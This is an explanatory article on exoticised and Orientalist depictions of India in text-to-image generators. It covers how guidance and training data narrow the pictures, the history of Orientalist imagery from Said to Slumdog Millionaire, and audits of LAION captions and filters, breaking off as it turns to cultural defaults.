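# Orientalised and exoticised depictions of Indian and other non-Western cultures in text-to-image generators

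## What an exoticised image is and how image generators work

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When the prompt mentions India or another non-Western country, the pictures often repeat a few motifs, such as sarees, turbans, dusty streets, very bright colours and old monuments. Critics connect this pattern with Orientalism, Edward Said's term for the Western tradition of describing the East as a single, backward and exotic opposite of the West.

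One case from late 2023 contains most of the problem. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, report that Indian focus-group participants asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a freely available generator, for "Indian women in Suits". The pictures showed only women in sarees. "Indian people in Suits" had produced suit jackets, but almost exclusively on men, and "Indian people in Western attire" had mostly put the women in sarees again. (In India a woman's "suit" can also mean a salwar kameez, a long tunic over trousers. A saree is not that either.)

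Individually, the pictures showed nothing untrue, since many Indian women wear sarees. Why a system produces a saree when someone has typed "suits" depends partly on how it makes pictures.

### From captions to a picture

Developers start with a very large number of captioned pictures. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes training a generator on 800 million picture-caption pairs. The team first discarded pictures that were small, blurred, watermarked or sexually explicit, along with any that scored too low on an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality. Because captions from the web are often short and sometimes wrong, the team then used GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text), to write a new caption of about 109 words for each remaining picture. These steps determine which photographs of an Indian street the generator learns from, and which words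 go with them.

Before the image network can use a prompt, a separate network called the text encoder splits it into words or pieces of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used encoders in the style of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the later move to T5, a language model, and then to the large language models that also run chatbots. In these encoders, the numbers for "women" depend on the words around it, so the image network receives different numbers for "women" in "Indian women" than for "women" alone.

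An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar items get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a picture of a woman in a red saree might have the embedding (3, 4), one of a woman in a blue saree (4, 3), and one of a woman in a grey suit (4, −3). Each has length 5. The two saree pictures score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the red saree and suit pictures score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

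Much of the research on cultural bias relies on scores like these, which provide limited information. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, subtract the cosine similarity from 1 to measure how much a result changes when a country is mentioned. They note that a large distance is not necessarily a fault, because a living room in Italy should differ from one with no country specified. The score also doesn't identify what changed, such as the style of furniture or the number of elephants.

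The picture begins as random noise, like the static on an untuned television. In training, the developers blend a real picture *x*₀ with noise *x*₁ in varying proportions:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

At *t* = 0.3 the blend is 70% picture and 30% noise. The network receives the blend and the encoded caption, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the picture. Most leading systems now use this method, called flow matching. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, with much the same effect. Both usually work on a compressed version of the picture. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, predicts the difference, takes a small step towards the picture and repeats. *Lens* takes 20 steps by default. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad layout and main colours already show in the first prediction. Different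 starting noise should give a different picture, which is why one prompt can produce four different pictures.

### How guidance narrows the range

Images made this way tend to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they sometimes drop the caption, so that the network learns to predict both with and without one. At each step of making an image the system then computes both predictions and exaggerates the gap between them:

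guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × prediction with prompt − *w* × prediction without prompt

If an entry is 3 with the prompt and 2 without it, a guidance strength of *w* = 4 gives 5 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 7. Guidance at this strength multiplies the difference the prompt makes by five, in this case from 1 to 5.

The method imitates an earlier one, which multiplies the chance of each picture by the probability, raised to the power *w*, that a classifier shown the picture would name the right caption. Guidance of this kind favours pictures whose captions are easy to guess. Suppose that 60% of the training pictures with the caption "Indian woman" show sarees and 40% show trousers, and that a classifier would guess the caption with probability 0.9 from a saree and 0.3 from trousers. At *w* = 2 the weights become 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486 and 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036, and sarees rise from 60% of the output to 93%. These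 figures are invented, and Ho and Salimans caution that their own method does not correspond exactly to any classifier. Still, the example shows how a generator could produce a national sign much more often than it appears in the training data, without anyone intending it.

Lee and colleagues show this more starkly with points on a plane instead of pictures. Of these points, 80% lay in eight clusters on an inner ring and the rest in eight clusters on an outer ring. With guidance on, the samples covered the inner ring but missed the outer clusters altogether.

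The best measurements here of actual images are from 2024 and cover models that are now outdated. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, varied the guidance on three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL). They measured variety by averaging the cosine similarity over every pair of pictures from the same prompt. In most cases, stronger guidance brought the pictures closer to the prompt and made them more alike. They also prompted the models for everyday objects in six world regions, and found that the gaps between regions widened as the settings moved from variety towards realism. They suggest this might exacerbate stereotypes. South Asia was not one of the six regions, so the findings apply to India only by analogy.

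The narrowing persists in newer models. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues found in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) that FLUX.1-dev, released in 2024 and still widely used, gives nearly redundant pictures for "a portrait photo of a woman". Guidance is only one cause. Many developers now finish training by rewarding pictures that people like, and *DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues that if the reward is calculated for each picture separately, the type with the highest average reward eventually replaces all the others.

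Many products also use a language model to rewrite the prompt before the image network receives it, so a saree in the image may come from a word the user never typed. Urman and colleagues note that users of commercial systems usually cannot see the new wording or turn off the rewriting. The technical reason for rewriting is that a generator trained only on long captions handles short prompts badly. Zeng and colleagues built one such model, which scored 0.17 on a test of short prompts and 0.73 once a language model had expanded them.

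### Five different faults

Researchers classify pictures like those of the sarees as representational harm, which comes from how a text or image portrays a group. A 2017 paper by Barocas and colleagues distinguishes it from allocative harm, which denies people a resource such as a loan or a job. It helps to separate five faults within representational harm because they need different evidence. Ghosh and colleagues recorded the first four examples below, which are again from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in late 2023.

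A stereotype is an overgeneralised belief about people based on the group they belong to. The prompt "poor Indian family" produced images with frowning faces and muted clothes, while "rich Indian family" produced smiles and colour. One participant also thought the poor family had darker skin.

Exoticism has more to do with how a whole culture looks. A few of its features are overused in every general depiction, often making the depiction less accurate. For the prompt "Indian market", the generator produced lanes hung with orange strings and coloured with patches of pink and neon blue. Participants found the stalls mostly plausible but the colours absurd.

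In this research, cultural misappropriation means placing details of one culture or subculture in a picture of another where they do not belong. For example, the figures generated for "Indian dance" held the postures of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but wore their ornaments above the forehead, whereas Odissi dancers wear their headgear near the back of the head. A viewer who knows Odissi can identify this fault from a single picture.

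Erasure is what a set of images leaves out, so no single image can establish it. For example, the prompt "Festivals of India" produced images with garlands and forehead marks in the style of Hindu festivals, but nothing from Muslim, Christian, Buddhist or Sikh festivals.

The last fault, failure to recognise a subject, involves no caricature. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) found that four generators of the time, including DALL-E and Imagen, could not render Rabindranath Tagore's painting style, although they rendered Monet's in an easily recognisable form.

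### What would count as getting it right

No picture of a woman in a saree is wrong by itself, so complaints about sarees are often about how frequently they appear. *SoS* (2026) reports that for one generator, more than 16% of the automatic descriptions of images from Hindi prompts mention a saree, though whether that is too many depends on how many of the images needed a woman in them. Complaints can also be about sarees that remain after the user has asked for something else, or about everything the sarees displace. Pakistani participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues reasoned the same way about veils, which they considered unremarkable in a picture of Eid but a problem when every picture of a Muslim woman has one.

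Frequency is hard to prove from a few pictures. If exactly half of a generator's Indian women wore sarees, four pictures in a row would all show sarees one time in sixteen by chance, and Qadri and colleagues say that four images per prompt cannot support claims about distributions. Persistence can be shown with much less data, because each of the women in the "suits" pictures contradicted the prompt, regardless of what further pictures would have shown.

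There are three standards for judging what a fair set of images would contain, and one is population statistics. When "Indian woman" produced women who looked like villagers, participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues were not much troubled, given that almost 65% of India was rural by the paper's reading of the 2011 census. This standard can only be applied where there are statistics, and the paper has census figures for residence and religion but none for dress. Meeting the standard also doesn't prevent the erasure of minorities. Almost 80% of Indians are Hindu, so if a generator drew festivals in exact proportion to believers, about 41% of sets of four pictures would show only Hindu festivals (0.8⁴).

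A second standard is the user's request, which should take priority when it is specific. The prompt "Indian woman from South Bombay" names one of the most expensive districts in the country, yet it produced pictures much like those for "Indian woman". The size of India's rural population doesn't justify that result. Most prompts, however, leave dress, region and religion open, and some users want an exotic image. A travel agent who types "colourful Indian market" and gets neon colours has no reason to complain, even if the people who shop there object to the picture.

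The third standard is the judgement of the people depicted, who disagree among themselves. In the groups that Qadri and colleagues convened, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected to how Indian the pictures of "South Asia" looked, a point the Indian groups raised less forcefully. A Dalit academic, from the castes at the bottom of the hierarchy, described demeaning details in pictures of Dalit life that other participants did not identify. Ghosh and colleagues had no Muslim participants to ask about the missing festivals. Participants in the earlier study also disliked the dusty streets and the poverty, but the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been largely upper-class and urban. Focus group participants could sincerely favour a different share of village scenes from the one census figures would suggest.

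## Exotic images of India and the East before AI

Western pictures of India relied on temples, turbans and snake charmers for more than a century before image generators existed. The best-known explanations of why these pictures look alike come from literary studies and anthropology, so they need some adjustment to apply to images.

### The argument of *Orientalism*

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said uses the term in three connected senses. The first is the academic study of the East. The second is a habit of thought that starts from a basic difference between "the Orient" and "the Occident", which he finds in both Aeschylus and Victor Hugo. The third, which begins around the late eighteenth century, is an institution for dealing with the Orient by describing, teaching, settling and ruling it.

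Said starts from the claim that East and West are categories people made, not facts of nature. Europeans defined themselves partly by describing what Orientals supposedly were not. Who did the describing depended on power. Said's example is the novelist Gustave Flaubert, whose meeting with an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem, produced an influential European model of the Oriental woman. She never described her own feelings or history. Flaubert, who was foreign, male and comparatively rich, did so for her and told his readers in what way she was "typically Oriental". Universities, museums and governments kept circulating such descriptions until these became a filter through which Westerners saw the Orient.

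Said adds some qualifications that his followers often drop. He denies that Orientalism is a Western plot, or a set of lies that would collapse once someone told the truth. He also studies how well the descriptions of the East match one another, and sets aside how well they match the real East. Checking the accuracy of a body of images therefore can't settle whether it is Orientalist in his sense, since it could be Orientalist even if every picture in it were accurate.

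Said also writes that until the early nineteenth century "the Orient" had meant only India and the Bible lands, but he limits his study to the British, French and American experience of Arabs and Islam. Critics of Indian images are therefore using a theory built on other cases. Ronald Inden extended it to India in *Imagining India* (1990), arguing that Western scholars had turned caste into the essence of Indian society. In *Indian Traditions and the Western Imagination* (1997), Amartya Sen distinguished three Western approaches to India: looking for wonders ("exoticist"), treating it as a territory to govern ("magisterial"), and collecting and classifying ("curatorial"). Sen thought that curatorial curiosity often had little to do with a wish to rule, and that foreign enthusiasm for Indian mysticism had led Indians themselves to neglect their traditions of logic and mathematics.

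### Repetition and time

The cultural theorist Stuart Hall, in *The Spectacle of the 'Other'* (1997), applied similar ideas to photographs, advertisements and films. Viewers understand a picture partly through the other pictures they have seen, so Hall studied the whole stock of images through which a society sees a group at a given time, which he called a regime of representation. He saw no harm in sorting people into types, which everyone does, but a stereotype reduces people to a few vivid traits and treats those traits as natural and permanent. He expected to find stereotypes where one group has far more power than another.

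Hall also noticed that stereotypes tend to come in opposed pairs, with the same people shown as both noble and savage. This helps explain how India can be portrayed as both a land of maharajas and a land of slums without either image discrediting the other. This pattern also made him cautious about adding positive images as a remedy, which he thought would widen the range but not necessarily displace the negative ones.

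The anthropologist Johannes Fabian made the argument about time in *Time and the Other* (1983). Birth (2008), in *The creation of coevalness and the danger of homochronism*, explains it with two sentences. "The X were matrilineal" invites a reader to ask when, and on what evidence. "The X are matrilineal" implies that they always have been and always will be. Anthropologists talked with people in a particular year but later wrote about them in the second way, which put those people outside history. Fabian called this allochronism, the placing of others in a different time from one's own. A photograph captioned "Indian woman" invites the same mistake, because the undated caption would fit a picture from 1870 as well as one from 2020.

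Birth accepts the criticism but doubts that the problem is simple to fix. During fieldwork in Trinidad, Birth interviewed two men about local attitudes to punctuality. One, Raj, placed every story in a scheme of young and old people, now and "long time" ago, and he and Birth felt they were talking within a shared history. The other, Robert, gave brief answers that Birth could not place, even though they had known each other for a year and a half. Birth also warns of the opposite error, homochronism, which is fitting other people into the academic's own version of history. Correcting pictures of India by replacing every village with a glass office tower would risk this error.

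### Gérôme's snake charmer

Jean-Léon Gérôme painted *The Snake Charmer* in about 1879. It shows a boy from behind, performing with a python for a row of armed men who sit against a wall of blue tiles. The painting appeared on the cover of *Orientalism*, though the book never discusses it.

In *The Imaginary Orient* (1983), the art historian Linda Nochlin focused on what Gérôme had left out of *The Snake Charmer*. Nothing in the scene places it in the 1870s, a decade of upheaval in the Ottoman Empire. No Europeans appear, although Gérôme painted for European and American buyers. He could have included them, as the photographer Francis Frith, whose Egyptian prints he knew, often did when photographing ruins. Nobody is working, and the brushwork is hidden, so the painting looks like a record of something Gérôme saw. Nochlin took the damaged tiles as a hint that the people shown had neglected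 their own heritage.

Gérôme could not have seen this scene. Lees (2012), in *Nineteenth-Century European Paintings at the Sterling and Francine Clark Art Institute*, traces its parts to different places. Snake charming was an Egyptian practice, not an Ottoman one, but the tiles come from the Topkapi Palace in Istanbul. The floor resembles that of a mosque in Cairo, one man wears a Persian helmet, and the snake matches no single species. Gérôme copied some of the Persian inscriptions almost exactly, down to a small tulip that pierces one of the letters. Elsewhere he painted meaningless shapes that look like writing. He almost certainly worked from photographs, which would explain why his tiles have much less red than the real ones.

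Lees argues that the correct details made the painting more exotic, because they persuaded viewers that the whole scene was real. Anyone who knows Gérôme's sources can show that he mixed them, which is cultural misappropriation by the definition Ghosh and colleagues later gave for generated images. Nochlin's charge of colonial ideology is harder to prove, because it depends on how the painting affected its viewers. She later softened a little, and the Getty reported her admission, at a panel discussion 27 years after her essay, that the paintings had seduced her too.

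In June 2026 the Metropolitan Museum in New York opened an exhibition called *Orientalism: Between Fact and Fantasy*. In *Did we all get Orientalism wrong?*, Budick (2026) found the exhibition's best challenge to Nochlin and Said in the work of Osman Hamdi Bey, who trained in Paris and ran the Ottoman Imperial Museum. His *At the Mosque Door* (1891) has Gérôme's meticulous finish, but its women wear Western bustles and carry parasols with their Ottoman clothes. Meticulous technique evidently doesn't make a painting Orientalist, but the parasols somewhat support Nochlin, because they are the kind of detail Gérôme chose not to paint. In *The Failure of "Orientalism"*, TonThat (2026) had hoped the exhibition would offer new insights from scholars of colour and was disappointed.

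### Photographs and their labels

Photography added labels that identified the people shown by group. *The People of India*, edited by John Forbes Watson and John William Kaye, appeared in eight volumes between 1868 and 1875. It began as a private collection of the governor-general, Lord Canning, and his wife, and became an official project after the uprising of 1857. Most of its 468 photographs present one person or a small group as representative of a tribe, caste or occupation. The text beside them uses generalisations of Fabian's form "the X are" to describe the group's dress, habits and supposed character, sometimes including how far the British could trust it.

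The Indian Muslim reformer Syed Ahmad Khan saw the volumes at the India Office in London in 1869 and wrote that the pictures made Indians look like the equals of animals. He worried about what young Englishmen would conclude from them before leaving to govern India. One such man asked Khan's son Mahmud whether he was a Hindustani. Mahmud blushed, said yes, and quickly explained that he was not one of the aborigines, since his ancestors had come from elsewhere. The family was evidently embarrassed partly because the volumes grouped them with people they considered beneath them.

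Postcards brought photographs of labelled types to a much larger public. In *The Colonial Harem* (1981), the Algerian writer Malek Alloula studied cards of Algerian women that French photographers sold in the first decades of the twentieth century. The photographers rarely had access to women at home, so they hired models and posed them in studios with props. Alloula found the same model in the same outfit on three cards, labelled as a young Bedouin woman, a young woman from the South and a young Kabyle woman, so the labels were not reliable evidence of how women from these groups looked. Publishers in India also sold postcards of dancing girls, holy men and snake charmers, as well as many of railway stations and shopping streets.

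The first careful count of such images was in *Reading National Geographic* (1993), for which Catherine Lutz and Jane Collins took one photograph at random from each of 594 articles about non-Western people published between 1950 and 1986. Two people coded each picture for 22 features, such as dress, setting and activity. Lutz and Collins concluded that the magazine made its subjects exotic, close to nature and often sexualised. It also idealised them, often showing ritual and colourful dress but rarely hunger, illness or violence. The magazine therefore did not specialise in the images of poverty that many Indians now object to in foreign pictures. The results cover the non-Western world as a whole, with no separate figures for India.

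*National Geographic* later judged its own coverage more harshly. For its April 2018 issue, the editor, Susan Goldberg, asked the historian John Edwin Mason to examine the archive, and she introduced his findings under the headline "For Decades, Our Coverage Was Racist". Mason found that until the 1970s the magazine mostly ignored Americans who were not white, except as labourers and servants, while it showed people abroad as happy hunters and noble savages. A 1916 caption described Aboriginal Australians as the lowest in intelligence of all human beings. Mason's findings are one historian's reading, not a count, but they cover the decades before Lutz and Collins's sample begins.

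Steve McCurry made some of the magazine's most famous pictures of India, including one from 1983 of women in red huddling together in a Rajasthan dust storm. In *A Too-Perfect Picture* (2016), the critic and photographer Teju Cole complained that McCurry's photographs of India, taken over forty years, suggested a much earlier period, with looms and umbrellas but no laptops or escalators. Cole preferred Raghubir Singh, an Indian photographer who used colour just as strongly and considered it native to Indian art. Singh's photographs are full of cars, mirrors and people going about their business. Strong colour therefore becomes a problem when a picture offers little else, or when the colour has no source in the place.

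### Film up to *Slumdog Millionaire*

Feature films could invent scenes that photographers had to find or stage. In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* (1984), guests at an Indian palace eat live snakes, eyeball soup and chilled monkey brains, while a cult practises human sacrifice beneath the palace. Indian officials objected to the script, and the crew filmed in Sri Lanka. Ghosh and colleagues cite a gentler film, *Eat Pray Love* (2010), whose American heroine goes to India to "find herself". She stays in an ashram, a religious retreat, so the India she sees is largely spiritual practice.

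Danny Boyle's *Slumdog Millionaire* (2008), about a boy from a Mumbai slum who wins a television quiz, received eight Academy Awards but drew angry protests in India. Early in the film, the boy drops into a latrine pit to get the autograph of the film star Amitabh Bachchan. Bachchan wrote on his blog that if the film showed India as a dirty, underdeveloped country, people should know that rich countries had a murky underside too. Many slum residents objected more to the word "dog" in the title than to how the film showed India.

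But Slumdog Millionaire is based on a novel by an Indian diplomat, Vikas Swarup, and had an Indian co-director, Loveleen Tandan, and an Indian composer, A. R. Rahman. It shows a call centre and new apartment towers as well as slums, so it does not freeze India in the past. The stronger complaint concerns the regime of representation around the film, meaning the wider set of images through which viewers knew India. Those who had seen few other films about modern Mumbai had little to compare with scenes such as the one in the latrine.

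### Images made inside India

The director Satyajit Ray was an early critic of exotic images of India. In *Problems of a Bengal Film Maker* (1958), he argued that Indian directors could profit from foreigners' curiosity about the East as long as they did not pander to a taste for the "false-exotic". He conceded that keeping old myths about India alive might pay better than demolishing them.

Ray then faced the opposite accusation. In 1980 Nargis, a former Hindi film star who had become a member of parliament, said he was exporting Indian poverty to Western audiences. She wanted films about modern India, and gave dams as an example. Ray's most famous film, *Pather Panchali* (1955), follows a very poor family in a Bengali village. It also gives each family member a temper, a sense of humour and particular wishes, which is roughly what a portrayal needs to avoid stereotype in Hall's account.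 A test that counted only thatched huts would miss this and rate the film as highly stereotyped.

Hindi cinema has its own conventions for representing India, and research cited by Ghosh and colleagues describes its typical Indian as northern and Hindu. Over about seventy years, its characters overwhelmingly had traditionally Hindu names. The Northeast, a group of states joined to the rest of India by a narrow corridor, rarely appeared. When it did, directors often used it as a romantic landscape with a slow rural life, in contrast to the busy cities elsewhere. In *Mary Kom* (2014), Priyanka Chopra, who is not from the Northeast, played a champion boxer from the northeastern state of Manipur.

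In Hindi films, Muslim characters often appear as terrorists or as enemies with links to Pakistan. The alternative is the "good Muslim", who proves his loyalty by opposing them. *Sarfarosh* (1999) has both a Pakistani singer who smuggles weapons and a Muslim police inspector who resents having to prove his loyalty. These stereotypes do not depend on a Western gaze, so a collection of pictures drawn only from Indian sources could correct some foreign clichés and still present northern Hindus as representative of all Indians.

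Tourism promoters sell the exotic because few people travel far to see something ordinary. Air India adopted its mascot, a bowing Maharajah with a turban and a large moustache, in 1946. The Ministry of Tourism launched its "Incredible India" campaign in 2002, with saturated photographs of palaces, yoga and wildlife. One advertisement put a tiger above the line "Not all Indians are polite, hospitable and vegetarian", which makes fun of a stereotype but also depends on it. Unlike Flaubert's portrait of the courtesan, these images come from Indian institutions, though the villagers in the photographs may have had little more say in how they were shown than she did.

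### Five recurring tropes

These media supply a small set of tropes that researchers often find in generated images. The examples from inside India show that a trope is weak evidence of who made a picture.

| Trope | What viewers see | Dated example | Related case inside India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in time | Nothing that belongs to the present day | *The Snake Charmer*, c. 1879 | Hindi cinema's slow, rural Northeast |
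| Poverty | Slums and hardship standing for the country | *Slumdog Millionaire*, 2008 | Nargis's charge against Ray, 1980 |
| Excess colour | Saturated colour as the main point, or colour with no source in the place | McCurry's women in a dust storm, 1983 | "Incredible India", from 2002 |
| Fixed costume | One form of dress identifying a whole group | *The People of India*, 1868–1875 | Air India's Maharajah, 1946 |
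| Religion as the whole of life | Worship or spiritual practice crowding out everything else | *Eat Pray Love*, 2010 | Yoga in "Incredible India", from 2002 |

As with sarees, a single case rarely proves much, because a film about a slum has to show poverty.

### Objections and replies

Robert Irwin, a historian of the Middle East, wrote the fullest attack on Said in *For Lust of Knowing* (2006). Irwin argues that most Orientalist scholars were driven by curiosity, religion or a love of difficult languages, and that few were much use to an empire. German scholars led the field for much of the nineteenth century, when Germany ruled no territory in the Middle East. Some British scholars opposed imperial policy outright, including Edward Browne of Cambridge, who campaigned for Iran's constitutional movement. Irwin also lists many factual mistakes in Said's work and doubts that all of them were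 honest.

Said had already replied to the point about Germany in *Orientalism Reconsidered* (1985), where he wrote that no critic had explained why the omission mattered. But it matters because if the Germans described the East in the same way without colonies there, colonial rule can't be the main cause of the style, and if they described it differently, the theory covers Britain and France and shouldn't be extended to "the West". Irwin's book is about scholars, though, and defending their grammars and dictionaries does little to defend postcards or *Temple of Doom*. Irwin weakens the explanation of why Western images of the East look alike more than he weakens the observation that they do.

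Other critics found the theory inconsistent. The Marxist critic Aijaz Ahmad, in *In Theory* (1992), complained that Said dates Orientalism sometimes to ancient Greece and sometimes to the eighteenth century, and that he wavers over whether Europeans misdescribed a real East or invented the only one there was. The dates are defensible because Said attaches them to different senses of the word, and an old habit of thought could acquire institutions later. Ahmad's other complaint is more serious, because calling a description false requires some account of the truth, and Said deliberately offers none. A critic who calls a picture of India inaccurate as well as Orientalist therefore needs other evidence about how people in India dress and live. Researchers who later tried to turn Said's theory into a test for image generators faced the same problem.

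Art historians object that he leaves too little room for admiration. John MacKenzie argued in *Orientalism: History, Theory and the Arts* (1995) that many Western artists and designers respected what they borrowed, and that it changed their own work. The curators of the Metropolitan's exhibition make a similar case. Budick reports that foreign demand revived struggling workshops in Cairo and Damascus, whose craftsmen mixed local practice with cosmopolitan fashion. This is good evidence against the view that people in the East were passive, but weaker evidence against the charge of exoticism, because an admirer can also reduce a place to a few beautiful things, and a workshop that depends on admirers has a reason to keep making them.

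Perhaps the most useful objection came from a sympathetic reader, the Syrian philosopher Sadiq al-Azm. In *Orientalism and Orientalism in Reverse* (1981), he pointed to Arab and Islamic thinkers who kept the idea of an essential difference between East and West but ranked the East higher. Said (2003), in his *Preface to the twenty-fifth anniversary edition*, also complained of misinterpretation, though by then with more irony than irritation. The reversal al-Azm described can happen with India too. Someone who answers a picture of a slum by insisting that the real India is ancient and spiritual replaces one trope in the table with two others.

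## Web-scraped training images and the first audits, 2021 to 2023

Developers collect training pictures from the web, which holds many scans of colonial photographs and postcards of India. Photographers and advertisers still make new pictures in the same style. An image generator could learn the style from both old and new pictures, but none of the main studies of training data counted either kind. The studies do measure several of the steps between a photograph and a generated picture, mostly in collections from LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021.

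LAION built these collections by taking links to pictures from an archive of web pages, along with their alternative text, the description a page gives for people who cannot see the picture (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*). LAION-400M (2021) had 400 million of these pairs, and LAION-5B (2022) had more than 5.8 billion. Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION-5B. Developers have since become more secretive, and Stability AI describes the training data of a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data". The LAION figures are therefore direct evidence about some generators of 2022 and 2023, but only a rough guide to later ones.

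### Whose photographs and whose captions

The best evidence on who takes the pictures comes from Africa. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) analysed 1.5 million pictures with location data from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that supplied several well-known training sets. Foreigners had taken most of the African pictures whose photographers were examined, while most photographers in a few European countries of similar population were local. The study classified photographers by the home location in their profiles, so an emigrant visiting family would count as a foreigner. The result may not apply to India, which has far more internet users than any African country and presumably more local photographers online.

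Captions are a further source of imbalance. According to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, LAION-5B has 2.3 billion image-text pairs with English captions, 2.3 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.3 billion with no clear language. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained mainly on the English part.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) identified the countries mentioned in captions from Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. They sampled up to a million English captions for each of 20 everyday nouns, such as "house", "car" and "flag". A language model picked out any place name and matched it to a country using a geographical database. About 55% of the English captions named no place. The table gives the percentages for the rest, along with results from smaller samples in three other languages.

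| Caption language | North America | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | 18.0 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 14.7 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 2.8 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Asia has about 60% of the world's people but a sixth of the English captions. How often a country appeared in those captions correlated strongly with the total size of its economy (0.84) but only weakly with income per person. Adding Hindi captions would help less than the last row suggests, because 15 of the 20 nouns, including "car" and "kitchen", each had fewer than 1,000 Hindi captions, too few to analyse.

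Captions also name places much more often for some subjects than for others. About 80% of the English captions for flags mentioned a place, compared with 17% for kitchens and 14% for wedding dresses. These captions would give a generator trained on them much more evidence about which country a flag belongs to than about what an ordinary Indian kitchen looks like.

Something similar probably happens with people. A company in Mumbai that posts a photograph of its accountant has little reason to caption it "Indian man", whereas someone selling a portrait of a holy man has good reason to. If so, pictures captioned "Indian" would be unusually full of things that look Indian to an outsider, even if the web had plenty of photographs of Indian accountants. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions for pictures of white people may leave out race because the writer takes it for granted. Both suggestions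 are plausible, but neither study tested them.

### What the filters kept

LAION used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to discard images whose captions seemed unrelated. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits this kind of filter on DataComp, another very large web collection. The filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries, and it removed data related to some marginalised groups at higher rates, although those groups were already scarce.

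LAION then used a second model to score how attractive each picture was. Taylor and colleagues found that the human ratings behind this model came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 reached 6.5. Among the pictures that reached 6.5, the researchers found that captions mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians more often than expected by chance, and men, Muslims or Jews less often.

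Captions mentioning Asian or African people also did better than those mentioning Europeans, so this filter did not simply exclude non-Western people. It may have favoured picturesque images of them. When Taylor and colleagues ran the model on art, it gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, city views and portraits. Many of the top-scoring web pictures came from sites where photographers and artists show or sell their work. A travel photographer's portrait of a holy man may well have survived the filter more easily than a snapshot of a bus queue, but the audit did not compare such pictures. Developers have used the top group mainly to refine models they had already trained, so its religious skew does not describe the bulk of the training data.

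Part of the apparent preference for European work in the art results is a preference for paintings. In the Metropolitan Museum's collection, 35 of 2,289 images of European paintings scored 6.5 or more (1.5%), compared with 60 of 30,597 images of Asian art (0.2%) and none of 13,054 images of Islamic art. However, only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts scored that high, which suggests that the model gives low scores to bowls and statues wherever they come from.

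### From varied data to similar pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. The software labelled about 28% of them white, four times the share of the next largest group, and could not classify more than half. The topics most distinctive of each group were fairly predictable. For South Asian men, they were kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood and Islam. The list for South Asian women had traditional music instead of cricket. For white people, the topics included ageing, pregnancy and ice hockey.

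This is the closest evidence that the data themselves link Indians with religion and performance, but it is partly circular. The researchers trained the software on pictures whose captions contained words tied to each region, so it may have learned to recognise South Asians partly by their clothes or surroundings. If so, it would more often miss South Asians in a plain office.

A generator can also narrow what it learned, and the 2026 study by Basu and colleagues measured this for objects. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different pictures a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of pictures, divides the table by the number of pictures, and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

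Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two pictures with cosine similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. In the earlier three-picture example, the two sarees had a similarity of 0.96, so together they count as about 1.1 pictures. The red saree and the grey suit had a similarity of 0, so they count as 2.

The researchers made 250 pictures for each noun and country with Stable Diffusion 1.3, a 2022 model trained only on the English part of LAION-5B. On average, the real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most of the generated pictures looked reasonably real, but almost none of the real pictures had a close match among them. Generated Indian cars tended to be old and battered, while the real pictures showed many kinds. The comparison is a little unfair because real captions often contain details that the prompt "photo of a car in India" lacks. Still,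 the cars are good evidence that the data were not the only problem. The guidance described earlier exaggerates whatever a prompt adds, so it would narrow the results in this way, though the study did not test it.

### When the prompt names no country

The first audits, which are planned tests of many images generated from chosen prompts, appeared while these models were new. One question was about a generator's cultural default, which is what it shows when the prompt doesn't specify a place.

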